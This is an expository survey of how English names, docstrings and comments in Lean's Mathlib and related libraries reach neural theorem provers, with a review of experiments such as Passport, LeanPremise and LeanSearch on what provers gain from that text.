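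"CHSH" and "tsirelson" in these names are labels. They record only whom mathematicians credit.

The docstring of `IsCHSHTuple` first describes a CHSH tuple as four self-adjoint involutions such that each *A* commutes with each *B*. "Self-adjoint" corresponds to star *A*₀ = *A*₀ and "involution" to *A*₀² = 1, so a reader can check the sentence against the twelve equations. The next sentence, on the "physical interpretation", is harder to classify. It describes the *A*s and *B*s as measurable quantities that are spacelike separated, meaning too far apart for light to pass between the measurements in time. This is an explanation if it is read as advice on how to think of the definition. But the module docstring gives spacelike separation as the reason the elements commute ("and hence commute"), which is a claim about physics. The formal text assumes commutation and contains nothing about distance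 or light.

The module docstring opens with the claim that the inequality is a foundational result which "implies that quantum mechanics is not a local hidden variable ...". The Lean 3 edition of Mathlib had the same sentence. Physicists accept the claim, but the Lean code in the file does not prove it. The theorems give only upper limits, 2 in one setting and 2√2 in the other, and the module docstring lists the proof that 2√2 can occur as future work. Without an example above 2, the theorems leave open the possibility that quantum mechanics never exceeds 2.

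The docstring also has remarks about its author, who compares the proof with "the proofs I've seen in the literature" and links to a Wikipedia article for another proof. These remarks contain no physics, but someone who wanted a prover to know nothing about people would have to consider them too.

Isabelle's library has stronger examples. Echenim, Mhalla and Mori (2023) write in the abstract of their library entry, *The CHSH inequality*, that Alain Aspect used the inequality to prove experimentally that Einstein's hypothesis of local hidden variables was incorrect. This is an experimental result, which no theorem could establish. In another Isabelle file, *Theory CHSH_Inequality*, a paragraph on why physicists introduced hidden variables comes shortly before a lemma about four real numbers.

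### Friends, politicians and gamblers

Mathlib's *The Friendship Theorem* uses more everyday words, but a reader can learn much less about the world from it. In the traditional version, if any two people in a group have exactly one friend in common, then one person, "the politician", is everybody's friend. Mathlib states the theorem for graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines joining some of them. Two vertices are friends if a line joins them, and a politician is a vertex joined to all the others. The Lean 3 edition of Mathlib had a declaration named `exists_politician`.

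The proof uses no property of friends or politicians. It supposes there is no politician and shows that every vertex must then have the same number *d* of neighbours. Counting shows that there are *d*² − *d* + 1 vertices. If *d* is less than 3, there is a politician, which contradicts the assumption. If *d* ≥ 3, the proof takes a prime *p* that divides *d* − 1 and the matrix that has a 1 wherever two vertices are joined and a 0 elsewhere. The diagonal entries of the matrix's *p*th power add up to 1 modulo *p* by one method and 0 by another, which is a contradiction.

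"Politician" is therefore a label. Its docstring defines the word as it is used in the file. The joke depends on already knowing that politicians want to be everyone's friend, which the file does not include.

The docstring that explains the theorem's hypothesis is wrong in the May 2026 copy. It requires exactly one common friend for "every pair of nonadjacent vertices", meaning pairs not joined by a line. The next theorem, `adjMatrix_sq_of_ne`, shows that the formal property covers every pair of distinct vertices, joined or not. In a pentagon, any two nonadjacent vertices have exactly one common friend, but there is no politician, so anyone who relied on the docstring would believe a false version of the theorem.

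A reader also cannot learn what a marriage is from Hall's marriage theorem. The theorem is that one can choose a different element from each of several finite sets exactly when any *k* of the sets together contain at least *k* elements. The sets traditionally represent each person's acceptable partners, but the mathematics is the same if they represent jobs or timetable slots.

Words from probability and computing are harder to grade because mathematicians have given them formal definitions. In modern probability, a random variable is a function and its expectation is an integral. The strong law of large numbers gives conditions under which averages of such functions converge to the expectation. Applying it to dice requires assuming that the functions describe dice, which is a claim about the world. The word "martingale" is associated with a betting strategy, but only a reader who has met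 the strategy elsewhere will know this.

Turing machines are different because their formal definition would still describe a simple computer if someone replaced every name in it with a random string. The computer has a tape, a set of states and a table of what to do next, and it halts when it reaches a point where the table gives no further step. A prover could learn a good deal about computation from such a file without any English. The English adds the connection to the computers that people build and run.

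### Claims about real computers

Mathlib's maintenance code contains direct statements about actual computers. Mathlib's *Text-based linters* describes a program that rejects file names such as `CON`, `PRN`, `AUX` and `COM1` because Windows forbids them, and the docstring cites a Microsoft web page as its source. The program also rejects names with an exclamation mark, which the operating system NixOS forbids. These are claims about the world, and those about Windows could become false if Microsoft changed it, while all of Mathlib's theorems would still hold.

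The same file defines three formats for reporting errors. One docstring describes output "aimed at humans" and another describes output for GitHub, the website where the Lean community keeps its code. From these few lines, a reader could gather that people and software both use the program's results and need them in different forms.

An inventory of only the mathematical files would miss all of this. Asher and Pellegrino leave metaprogramming out of their count of declarations, and Gangloff leaves out the folders that contain infrastructure, both reasonable choices for studies of mathematics. For a designer who wants a prover to know nothing about computers, these files may be the first to remove. If the prover works from theorem statements alone, they are also easier to do without than a file on algebra.

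### Documentation that adds nothing

At the other extreme, a docstring may be true and still give the reader almost no information. *Beyond Correctness* (Jiang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this in ACL2, another theorem prover. A true statement about a function is attributable if it is false for at least one other function with the same interface, meaning the same accepted inputs and the same type of result. Otherwise the statement is true of every function with that interface, so it adds nothing to the interface itself.

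For example, a language model wrote that the string returned by `implode` is never longer than the input, as measured by ACL2's function `len`. This is provable, but only because `len` returns 0 for every string, so it would also be true of any other function that returns a string.

Jiang and colleagues asked three language models for properties of 150 functions. For about a third of the functions, the models produced properties that ACL2 could prove but that were not attributable. The researchers then built a program that tests each property, turns it into an English sentence and tests the sentence again. A second language model confirmed 94.7% of the resulting sentences as attributable, compared with 82.9% when the program checked only for truth.

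These results are about documentation written by language models, and Mathlib's docstrings may be better or worse. The study's definition of an attributable statement is still useful for grading passages. Every such statement can be proved from the function's definition, so it belongs among the explanations. The test does not cover the sentence about quantum mechanics in the CHSH file, because that sentence does not describe a property of any function in the file.

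### Libraries about physics and computing

References to the world are incidental in most of Mathlib, but they are part of the subject in PhysLib, a Lean library for physics, and CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. Both are much smaller than Mathlib. Asher and Pellegrino count 207,000 lines in PhysLib, excluding a section called PhyslibAlpha, which accepts AI-generated contributions under lighter review. CSLib has 49,000 lines.

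Physics libraries are more likely to include claims about the world and physical explanations because of their purpose. The CHSH result can be stated as algebra, without mentioning physics, but an author in a physics library usually has to explain which physical quantity a definition represents. The number of such passages in PhysLib is unknown. Asher and Pellegrino studied the structure of the code and excluded comments when measuring the length of statements and proofs.

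One of their measurements concerns vocabulary. They trained a simple model on Mathlib to predict each token (a name, symbol or keyword) from the ones just before it, then tested it on other libraries. The score is in bits per token, and each additional bit means the model gave the actual tokens half as much probability on average.

| Library | Subject | Written mostly by | Lines | Declarations | Bits per token |
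|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Mathematics | People | 2,358,000 | 254,173 | 6.9 |
| PhysLib | Physics | People | 207,000 | 13,915 | 8.8 |
| CSLib | Computer science | People | 49,000 | 4,776 | 9.8 |
| CSLib Frontier | Computer science | AI | 1,836,000 | 109,786 | 9.4 |
| FormalFrontier | Mathematics | AI | 713,000 | 38,365 | 7.9 |
| Tau Ceti | Mathematics | AI | 6,500,000 | 366,101 | 8.1 |
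| Atlas | Mathematics | AI | 1,805,000 | 84,645 | 8.3 |

Asher and Pellegrino had hoped to use this distance to compare human and AI-generated code, but concluded that it mainly measures vocabulary. The table supports this conclusion. The two computer science libraries are furthest from Mathlib, although people wrote one and AI systems wrote the other. PhysLib comes next, and the AI-generated mathematics libraries are closer. However, the gap between PhysLib and those libraries is small compared with the range across Mathlib's own subject areas, which runs from 7.1 to 8.7 bits.

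The distance shows that PhysLib and CSLib use different words from Mathlib, but not that their words convey more about the world. A model trained on Mathlib would also do badly on a copy of Mathlib with every name replaced by a random string, and that copy would convey less. Someone still has to read the words to find out what they convey.

### How an inventory goes wrong

Searching the library for ordinary dictionary words greatly overcounts its references to the world, because mathematicians have given many everyday words technical meanings. A "field" in Mathlib is usually a number system in which one can divide, and sometimes one component of a structure. A "group" is a set with a certain kind of multiplication, and "ring", "ideal", "normal" and "kernel" also have technical meanings.

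The same search also misses `IsCHSHTuple`, which comes from physics but contains no word that a dictionary would classify as physical. It would miss the surname in `tsirelson_inequality` too, unless the word list included mathematicians. Reading and grading a sample of passages avoids both errors, although the grading takes judgement, as with the sentence about spacelike separation.

The list also depends on which source text is used. Mathlib's documentation website displays docstrings and section headings but leaves out ordinary comments. It can also show the same passage more than once. The description of the header linter, for instance, appears both as a module docstring and as the docstring of a declaration. Some docstrings contain the names of other declarations, and Kurgan and colleagues record these references as links in their graph of the library. Counting every word in a docstring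 as English would therefore count some identifiers twice.

Even the boundary of the library is uncertain. The friendship theorem is in Mathlib's Archive, a collection of one-off proofs that the same community writes and reviews, rather than in the main library. A prover trained only on the main library would therefore see no mention of politicians.

A training set may also extend well beyond Mathlib. The four AI-generated libraries in the table total about 10.9 million lines, roughly four times as many as the three human-written ones. AI systems wrote them with little or no line-by-line review, and Mathlib itself may contain text that contributors drafted with AI tools. Any comments and docstrings in these libraries could include claims about the world that a language model learned elsewhere. Mathlib contains only a small part of the English in the Lean code now available for training, so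 an inventory of it leaves most of that English unexamined.

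## Finding out which text a prover receives

To judge what a prover could learn from Mathlib's English, one has to look at the text that reaches the model, which is often much less than the library contains. Researchers turn the library into model input in several ways, and many of them leave out docstrings and comments. Fermat's little theorem shows the differences. Its entry in Mathlib begins:

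```lean
/-- **Fermat's Little Theorem**: for all nonzero `a : ZMod p`,
we have `a ^ (p - 1) = 1`. -/
theorem pow_card_sub_one_eq_one {p : ℕ} [Fact p.Prime]
    {a : ZMod p} (ha : a ≠ 0) : a ^ (p - 1) = 1 := by
```

The surrounding namespace adds the prefix `ZMod` to the name. The word "Fermat" appears only in the docstring.

### Training on source files

A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection, much of it from the web. If the collection includes Mathlib's source files, the model trains on all their text, including the authors' names in the opening comment. A file doesn't contain its own path, so the training text includes the path only if whoever assembled the collection kept it, although import lines contain the module names of other files.

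Developers of large models rarely publish a full list of their training data, so researchers usually have to infer whether a model trained on Mathlib. *AIProver* says this is likely for most language models because copies of Mathlib are widely available online. Its developers therefore tested their agent on theorems from Mizar and a textbook, for which they knew of no public Lean version. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that GPT-4 may have trained on proofs in their dataset, since many were on GitHub before its training cutoff.

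In the source file, the formal name `ZMod.pow_card_sub_one_eq_one` comes right after the theorem's docstring. A model trained on the file may therefore associate that name with the words "Fermat's Little Theorem", and with whatever else it learned about Fermat, even when a later prompt contains only the formal name.

### Extracted proof steps and printed states

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset. LeanDojo, a toolkit from Yang and colleagues, builds such a dataset by running a modified version of Lean that logs its operations. The record for each theorem includes the theorem's full name, its file path and a list of tactics. For each tactic, LeanDojo stores the proof states before and after it, and the full name and location of every premise cited in the tactic. The published sample records have no field for docstrings.

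The model receives only part of this record. Yang and colleagues used the data to train a prover called ReProver, which takes a proof state as input, usually with some retrieved premises, and learns to produce the tactic that a person wrote next. One sample record is for the Lean 3 theorem `real.angle.to_real_pi_div_two`. Without the retrieved premises, one of its steps becomes this training pair:

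```
input:   ⊢ -π < π / 2
target:  linarith [pi_pos]
```

The pair doesn't contain the theorem's name or the words "trigonometric" and "angle" from its file path. The input also lacks the name `real.pi`, because Lean prints that constant as π.

The proof of Fermat's theorem starts from this state:

```
p : ℕ
inst✝ : Fact (Nat.Prime p)
a : ZMod p
ha : a ≠ 0
⊢ a ^ (p - 1) = 1
```

A prover that receives only this text gets the author's variable names and the names of three definitions, `Fact`, `Nat.Prime` and `ZMod`, but not the name or docstring of the theorem it is proving. Proof states therefore contain much of the vocabulary that authors introduce in definitions, but none of the prose.

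A prompt can supply some of the information missing from the proof state. When Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 for comparison, they gave it the theorem's full name and file path along with the state. A model that had memorised the proof might reproduce it from the name alone, whether or not it used the meaning of the words in the name.

Fine-tuning can also add English that was never in the library. For *AIProver*, a language model wrote English versions of 18,757 theorems and proofs from Mathlib and CSLib, and the developers trained their model to produce the Lean from the English. Anyone who checked only the Lean half of that dataset would miss most of its English.

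### Retrieved premises and surrounding code

A prover that searches for premises may receive Fermat's theorem when the proof of another theorem needs it. In LeanDojo's sample records, the text of a premise is its source code without docstrings or comments. For Fermat's theorem, this would leave only the name and the formal statement, so "Fermat" would again be missing. ReProver retrieves 100 premises, joins them to the proof state and cuts off the result at 2,300 tokens. Its underlying model treats every byte as a token, and the symbol ℕ takes three bytes, so most of the 100 premises probably never reach the part of the model that writes tactics.

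In some systems, names also affect which premises the prover retrieves. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a prover that searches the names and statements of 176,873 Mathlib theorems by matching words, so a name's wording could change the model's input even if the model made no use of the name's meaning.

The text a system displays to people can be a misleading guide to what its model receives. *Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) presents a tool that suggests premises and proof steps to people working in Lean. When the tool suggests a premise that is ready to use, it shows the user the docstring, but the model that generates proof steps receives only the current goals and the text of the retrieved premises. To find out what a model receives, one has to inspect the exact string that the program sends to it.

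Some prompts include part of a source file. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests provers on 500 theorems from software-verification projects. Each prompt contains the earlier part of the theorem's own file, without its lemmas, and selected statements from other files, without their proofs. The published example includes the comment "Arithmetic expressions" as a section heading, so provers receive some comments, but none from inside the omitted proofs.

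### Agents that read the source

An agent is a language model that can call tools repeatedly and read the results. *AIProver* works in a folder with a complete copy of Mathlib and has tools for opening files, running commands and searching the library. It can open the file that contains Fermat's theorem and read the docstring, the comments and the list of authors. One of its tools, `lean_hover_info`, returns the text an editor shows when a person points at a name, which in Lean includes the docstring. Tan also gives a Lean agent tools that supply library documentation.

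The text an agent reads depends on the tool calls it makes. The final version of AIProver blocks further searches if the agent has used up its allotted searches without writing down a theorem. Researchers can find out which text the model received in a particular run by saving the output of every tool call.

| Route | Declaration names | Variable names | Module paths | Docstrings | Comments | Evidence |
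|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on source files | Yes | Yes | In import lines | Yes | Yes | Likely for most models, according to *AIProver* |
| Fine-tuning on extracted steps | Those in the state or tactic | Yes | No | No | No | ReProver, from Yang and colleagues |
| Printed proof state | Those in the state, unless notation hides them | Yes | No | No | No | LeanDojo, from Yang and colleagues |
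| Retrieved premises | Yes | Yes | No | None in the samples | None in the samples | ReProver, from Yang and colleagues |
| Prompt with surrounding code | Yes | Yes | In import lines | If the included part has any | Some | Xin and colleagues |
| Agent with file access | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the agent opens them | If the agent opens them | *AIProver* |

A single system can receive text by several routes. AIProver's model was pretrained and fine-tuned before it began to search files, so a docstring it never opens during a proof may still have influenced it during training.

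### Names as part of the answer

A prover has to write the names of the premises it cites, even if it gains nothing from their meaning. In the data from Yang and colleagues, 129,243 of 217,776 tactics (59%) cite at least one premise. Training rewards the model for reproducing the human tactic exactly, so it has to learn the full name `pow_card_sub_one_eq_one`, just as it would have to learn `k03` if Mathlib called the theorem that. A prover's ability to write Mathlib names correctly is therefore weak evidence that it uses their meaning.

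Retrieval makes the task easier because the model can copy a name from its input. Yang and colleagues randomly leave out half of the retrieved premises during training, so ReProver still has to produce some names from memory.

A model that can prove a theorem in English may still not know the library names it needs to prove it in Lean. *MA-ProofBench* (2026) presents 200 theorems in mathematical analysis and compares proofs in English with proofs in Lean. Another language model graded GLM-5.1's English proofs as fully correct for 165 of the theorems. In Lean, with 32 attempts per theorem, GLM-5.1 solved 1% of the easier theorems and none of the harder ones. Wrong names are only part of the reason, since Lean also rejects proofs for errors in types and syntax.

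### Invented lemma names

When a model can't supply a lemma's correct name, it often writes a plausible one instead, and Lean reports an unknown identifier. *MA-ProofBench* calls this error name fabrication when the model guesses a nonexistent name from Mathlib's naming conventions, and separately classifies cases where the theorem exists but the model omitted its namespace. *FATE* (2025), an algebra benchmark, has a similar category for wrong guesses at the names of existing lemmas.

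*Construction-Verification* (2026) describes a model that had to prove that the convex hull of a set is the intersection of all convex sets containing it. The model cited `convexHull_eq_sInter`, which does not exist. Mathlib does have `convexHull_eq_iInter`, which differs by one letter. In these names, `sInter` stands for the intersection of a set of sets, and `iInter` for the intersection of an indexed family. The paper attributes the error to memorised patterns, but one example is not enough to tell whether the model misremembered the real name or built a new one from Mathlib's naming rules.

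GPT-4's answers in the comparison by Yang and colleagues look more like names it constructed. For a goal about the integral of a power of cosine, it suggested `integral_pos_of_antimono_increasing_on`. The name follows Mathlib's usual pattern, with the conclusion before `of` and the condition after it, but it doesn't describe a sensible theorem. "Antimono" means decreasing, so the condition would require a function to be both decreasing and increasing.

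It is harder to determine how often models invent names. *MA-ProofBench* sorts a random sample of failed proofs by type of error, and one type covers references to definitions and theorems that don't exist or don't fit. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, this type and incomplete proofs together accounted for 80 of the sampled failures on the easier theorems and 78 on the harder ones. The paper calls these two types the main sources of failure, but the combined counts do not give a rate for invented names.

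Even a separate count of unknown identifiers would not directly measure how often models compose names. It would include omitted namespaces, typing errors and old names that Mathlib has since deleted. It would also miss correctly composed names, because they produce no error. Detecting them would require testing the model on theorems whose names were not in its training data or its prompt.

Many invented names seem close to useful ones. When Lean rejects a name, the prover in *VERITAS* splits it into words, searches the library for them and puts up to three real theorems in the next prompt. In a trial on ten theorems, the model then used one of the suggested names in 23 of 32 cases. This suggests that the words in the rejected names were often relevant, though it doesn't show that the resulting proofs worked.

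Agents can correct such errors before they finish. In *AIProver*'s tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without tools produced a file that compiled for 63.7% of problems, given four attempts at each. Inside an agent built for Lean, it produced one for every problem. A file that compiles contains no unknown names, but some of the improvement came from fixing other errors.

### What a name tells different models

A name can lead a model to use knowledge that is in neither the prompt nor the library. To a model pretrained on ordinary text, `card` may suggest counting, and `tsirelson_inequality` may suggest quantum mechanics. The second name contains only a surname and a common mathematical word, so the link to physics comes from the pretraining text. If such a prover does better with informative names, that doesn't show that it learned anything about the world from the library.

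For a model with no earlier training on English, `card` starts out as an arbitrary string. The model can still learn that theorems with `card` in their names usually mention `Fintype.card`, Mathlib's function for the size of a finite type, and this may help it guess names and choose premises. It would learn the same pattern if `zib` replaced `card` throughout the training data, apart from small effects such as how the tokenizer splits words into pieces. For a pretrained model, the replacement would also remove the connection between the name and what the model had already learned about counting.

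But docstrings put `card` near other English words, and a model might learn useful English from them alone. ReProver does not show whether one could. Its fine-tuning input contains no docstrings, but it is built on a model that had already learned from web text, so Mathlib's names were never arbitrary strings to it.

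## Measuring what provers gain from names and docstrings

One way to test whether a prover uses the English in a library is to give it more of that text and count how many more theorems it proves. The count is easy to misread because a name both distinguishes a definition from others and describes it in words. A prover that cannot tell addition from multiplication will improve once it receives any names at all, even meaningless ones such as `xq7` and `k03`.

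### Adding names to a Coq prover

*Passport* (Sanchez-Stern, First and colleagues, 2022) reports a detailed experiment of this kind on ASTactic, Tac and Tok, three existing provers for Coq. In each prover, a neural network proposes tactics and a search tries them in Coq for up to ten minutes.

All three networks receive formulas as trees with the names removed. The tree shows that a function takes two arguments, but not which function it is. Each network therefore receives the same tree for *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* and *a* − *b* = *b* − *a*, although the second equation is false. ASTactic's developers left names out partly because they feared that uninformative names such as `x` would make predictions worse.

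Passport puts the names back with three encodings. The simplest is a tag. Passport sorts names into global definitions (which include theorems), local variables and constructors. Constructors are the basic operations that build the members of a type, as `cons` builds a list from an element and a shorter list. A name that occurs at least 200 times in the training data gets its own number. This covers 427 global definitions, 135 local variables and 26 constructors. For rarer names, the tag gives only the category.

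Another encoding splits names into pieces called subwords. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair, producing a list of frequent letter sequences. With that list, Passport splits `posnatMult`, the multiplication of positive whole numbers in a cryptography library, into `pos`, `nat` and `Mult`. A small network then combines the pieces into one vector. Coq's addition of real numbers, `Rplus`, shares the piece `plus` with its addition of natural numbers, so when Passport encounters one, it can try tactics that worked with the other.

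Passport's last encoding adds the full module path, giving each common folder, file or module name its own tag. Coq's definitions of "and", "not" and "if and only if" are all in the module `Coq.Init.Logic`. A goal with many constants from that module is a good candidate for `intuition`, a tactic that breaks down logical connectives.

The researchers trained on 57,719 theorems from 97 Coq projects and tested on 10,782 theorems from 26 other projects. All three provers improved when given all three encodings.

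| Prover | Extra theorems with names | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ASTactic (retrained) | 304 | 29% |
| Tac | 136 | 14% |
| Tok | 318 | 33% |

The best enriched model proved 12.7% of the test theorems. Together, the three enriched models proved 38% more theorems than the three originals. The paper also reports a gain of 45%, from 1,259 theorems to 1,820, but this compares six models with three. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained one enriched model 20 times with the same code and data, and the 20 versions together proved 22% more theorems than one version did on average. Some of the 45% could therefore come from having more models rather than from the text they receive.

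Further experiments added the encodings separately.

| Text added | Starting point | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tags for global definitions | A small version of Tok, without names | 16% |
| Tags for constructors | The same | 8% |
| Tags for local variables | The same | 0.5% |
| Tags for all three categories | The same | 33% |
| Subwords | Tags for all three categories | 7% |
| Module paths | Tags for all three categories | 12.6% |

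The 20 repeated trainings produced versions that proved between 1,256 and 1,294 theorems, a spread of about 3%, so the 0.5% from local variables is well within the noise. A 7% gain on a model of that size is about 84 theorems, roughly twice the spread. But subwords made the results worse when the model received only global definitions or only constructors. The researchers suspect overfitting. They also chose 4,096 merges because that scored best among the values they tried, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

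### Which constant, and how it is spelled

The gain from names has two parts. Let *E* be the number of theorems a prover proves with all names erased, *O* the number with every name consistently replaced by an opaque string, and *N* the number with the real names. Then

*N* − *E* = (*O* − *E*) + (*N* − *O*).

The first bracket is the gain from identifying each constant, and the second is the gain from the wording. Passport's main comparison measures only their sum, *N* − *E*.

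The tags give some idea of how much of the total gain comes from telling constants apart and how much comes from the wording of their names. A tag is only a number, so replacing `plus` with `xq7` in every project would not change the network's input. Tags alone led to 33% more theorems being proved, and most of that gain must come from telling constants apart. The wording still has a small influence, because two projects that each define their own `map` will share a tag. For local variables, this reuse of names is the main thing a tag can convey. For example, Coq authors usually write `hd` and `tl` for the head and tail of a list across files.

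Subwords depend on spelling, but the 7% gain from them combines the effect of wording with the effect of telling definitions apart. With tags alone, the network can't distinguish between global definitions that occur fewer than 200 times. Subwords let it do so, but random strings could have too. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers would have had to give each rare name a random spelling and retrain the model.

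Module paths reflect how people organise a library more than which words they choose. Each part of a path is a tag, so changing `Logic` to `m17` everywhere would not alter the network's input. The 12.6% therefore measures the benefit of knowing which definitions people group together. That information may be hard to get elsewhere, since Li and colleagues found that human groupings in Mathlib match the dependencies between results only loosely.

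None of these gains requires knowing English. Passport's network started without pretraining, so `plus` was only a sequence of letters that also appeared inside `Rplus`. The researchers note that the network can connect the two without knowing what real or natural numbers are. Passport is good evidence that a prover can exploit regular spelling, but no evidence that it learned what the words mean outside Coq.

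### Selecting premises by shared symbols

Names could also matter in premise selection, although the older methods compare whole formal symbols and ignore the words within their names. MePo, which Jia Meng and Lawrence Paulson developed for Isabelle, scores facts higher when their symbols occur in the goal, and gives rare symbols more weight. It accepts the facts that score above a threshold, adds their symbols to those of the goal, and repeats with a stricter threshold.

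The extra weight for rare symbols comes from text search, where a word that occurs in few documents is a better clue to a document's subject. A common formula gives a symbol that occurs in *n* of a library's *N* results the weight log(*N*/*n*). Suppose a library has 200,000 results. If equality occurs in half of them, its weight is log 2, or about 0.7. If `circumcenter` occurs in 20, its weight is log 10,000, or about 9.2. For a goal about a circumcenter, the selector will then suggest other results about circumcenters rather than every equation in the library. Later selectors used such symbols as input to machine learning. A nearest-neighbour method, for instance, finds earlier goals with similar symbols and suggests the premises from their proofs.

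These methods only test whether two symbols are the same, so renaming symbols consistently doesn't change their choices. Searches that split names into words, like the one in *VERITAS*, depend on the wording of the names.

In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared MePo with their own neural selector, LeanPremise, which reads names and docstrings. A hammer sends a goal and some selected premises to external automatic provers, then rebuilds any proof they find inside the proof assistant. The researchers tested the selectors in the same hammer on 500 Mathlib theorems. In the table, a premise counts as found if it is among the selector's first 32 suggestions. The last column gives the number of theorems the hammer proved in at least one of its four settings.

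| Selector | Needed premises found | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| ReProver | 38.7% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise (largest model) | 72.7% | 33.3% |
| The premises of the human proof | Not applicable | 43.0% |

LeanPremise adds 16.4 percentage points to a hammer without premises, and MePo, which cannot read words, adds 10.6. We can't attribute the 5.8-point difference to wording alone, because LeanPremise also trained on 5.8 million pairs of goals and premises, from which it could have learned formal patterns that MePo misses. The difference might be slightly larger in a fair comparison, since the researchers tuned MePo's settings on the test data.

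ReProver, the retrieval-based prover from Yang and colleagues, also takes names as input but did worse than MePo. Its retriever was trained to find premises for the next tactic, whereas a hammer needs premises for the whole remaining proof. In selecting premises for a hammer, a suitable training target may matter more than access to words.

### How a goal and a premise become vectors

LeanPremise, like most recent search tools for Lean, compares texts by turning them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It works as follows.

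1. Lean prints the current goal and its hypotheses as text.
2. A neural network, the encoder, turns this text into a vector of 384 or 768 numbers, depending on the model's size.
3. The same encoder turns the text of each premise into a vector of the same length. A server stores these vectors, so it only has to compute new ones for theorems that the user has just added.
4. The server compares the goal's vector *u* with each premise's vector *v* by the cosine of the angle between them, sim(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|).
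5. The server returns the premises with the highest values.

If each vector had only two numbers, a goal at (3, 4) and a premise at (4, 3) would have similarity 24/25, or 0.96. A premise at (4, −3) would have similarity 0 and would rank far down the list.

The encoder learns from human proofs which texts belong together. At each training step, LeanPremise takes 256 goals. Each comes with one premise from its human proof and three premises that the proof doesn't use. For each goal, the program computes

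*q* = exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ)),

where *s*⁺ is the goal's similarity to its own premise, the *s*⁻ are its similarities to the unsuitable premises in the whole batch, and τ is 0.05. Training adjusts the encoder to bring *q* closer to 1. The small τ magnifies differences. If the right premise has similarity 0.8 and a wrong one has 0.6, the right one counts exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55 times, as much.

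This procedure rewards the encoder for using any feature of the text that helps. The encoder could learn to match the string `circumcenter` in the goal with the same string in a premise, which is what MePo does. It could also learn that premises with `card` in their names suit goals about finite sets. Or it could rely on its training before Lean, because Zhu and colleagues started from encoders already trained on ordinary English text. A high score doesn't show which of these the encoder is doing.

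### The text that represents a premise

Search systems differ in how much English they attach to a premise. LeanPremise represents each premise by its docstring, if there is one, followed by the kind of declaration, its full name, its arguments and its type. Its text for Fermat's little theorem therefore includes the words "Fermat's Little Theorem", which ReProver's text leaves out. LeanPremise also switches off mathematical notation, so the encoder receives `Exists` for ∃, `Iff` for ↔ and `Membership.mem` for ∈. This adds English words, but they repeat what the symbols express.

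*LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write an English description of every declaration in Mathlib, starting with those that depend on no others. When the model describes a theorem, it receives the descriptions of the definitions that the theorem uses. A general-purpose encoder with no special training on Mathlib then encodes each description together with the declaration's kind and type and, for definitions, the formal body. At search time, another model reads the top 50 results alongside the query and reorders them.

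In *Lean Finder*, Lu, Emond and colleagues (2025) took a language model that already wrote Lean proofs and trained it to match queries with formal statements. Most of the English is in the queries. The 1.4 million training pairs include 582,102 questions that GPT-4o wrote in the style of real users. Other pairs match a formal statement with an English translation of it, or with a proof state in which it was useful.

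These searches can succeed through knowledge that isn't in Mathlib's text. Urysohn's lemma, which separates two closed sets by a continuous function, is named `exists_continuous_zero_one_of_isClosed` in Mathlib, so a search for "Urysohn's lemma" requires a system that connects the surname with the statement. Gao and colleagues tested LeanSearch v2 on six styles of query. The right declaration was among its first ten results for 84% of nicknames like this one, 82% of plain English statements and 73% of queries phrased in Lean. The link from nickname to statement could come from the model that wrote the descriptions or from the encoder's pretraining. Nicknames may also be easier to search for because only well-known results have them.

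### The tests that come closest

None of these three papers on search reports a numerical test that changes only the premises' names, docstrings or English descriptions, though several experiments come close.

The most direct evidence is in a footnote by Zhu and colleagues, who report that leaving the theorem's name out of the premise text "did not show performance gains" in preliminary experiments. They give no numbers, so the results may have stayed the same or become worse. The docstring was presumably still in the text, and so were the names of all the constants in the statement, so the footnote shows little more than that removing this one name did not help.

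The main ablation in the LeanPremise paper, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, doesn't isolate the effect of names. With what the paper calls naive data, LeanPremise found 66.8% of the needed premises instead of 71.9%, and the share of theorems proved fell from 37.6% to 35.2%. This version printed statements with ordinary notation and shorter names, but it also stopped filtering out 479 basic logical theorems and ignored premises that a proof mentions only in certain tactics. Any of these changes could explain the drop.

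Gao and colleagues tested LeanSearch v2 with other parts removed, but not without the English descriptions, so their results don't show how much the descriptions contribute. Without the reordering step, the right declaration was among the first ten results for 66% of queries, compared with 78% for the full system. They also tested the instructions that identify an item to the models as a theorem, a definition or an instance.

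In another comparison, Gao and colleagues gave systems a recent Mathlib theorem and asked for the main results that its proof needs. LeanSearch v2 found 46.1% of these results within ten suggestions, and LeanPremise found 4.8%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of English, because the systems differed in several ways. LeanSearch v2 received an informal description of the theorem as well as the formal statement, and it used large language models to plan a proof and revise its searches. LeanPremise received only the formal proof state and uses a far smaller model. Gao and colleagues also note that it was built for a different task, finding premises for the immediate goal.

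Lean Finder's developers varied the text of the query while keeping the model the same. They searched with 2,224 proof states, once as Lean prints them and once with an English description of the intended next step. The table shows how often the right premise was among the first ten results.

| Search system | Proof state only | Proof state and English |
|---|---|---|
| Lean Finder | 40.0% | 67.9% |
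| Real Prover Search | 34.3% | 39.2% |
| Lean State Search | 32.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 27.4% | 34.7% |

Lean Finder's large gain is partly due to its training, which included states with such descriptions but none without them. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose encoder without such training, gained only 7.3 points.

The descriptions also contain information that the proof state lacks. GPT-4o wrote each one after seeing the state both before and after the human author's next step. It had instructions not to reveal the theorem, but its descriptions could still indicate where the proof was going. A fairer comparison would be to give the search system both states in Lean notation and test whether the English adds anything. The experiment shows that a hint about the next step helps, but an English hint may be no better than a formal one.

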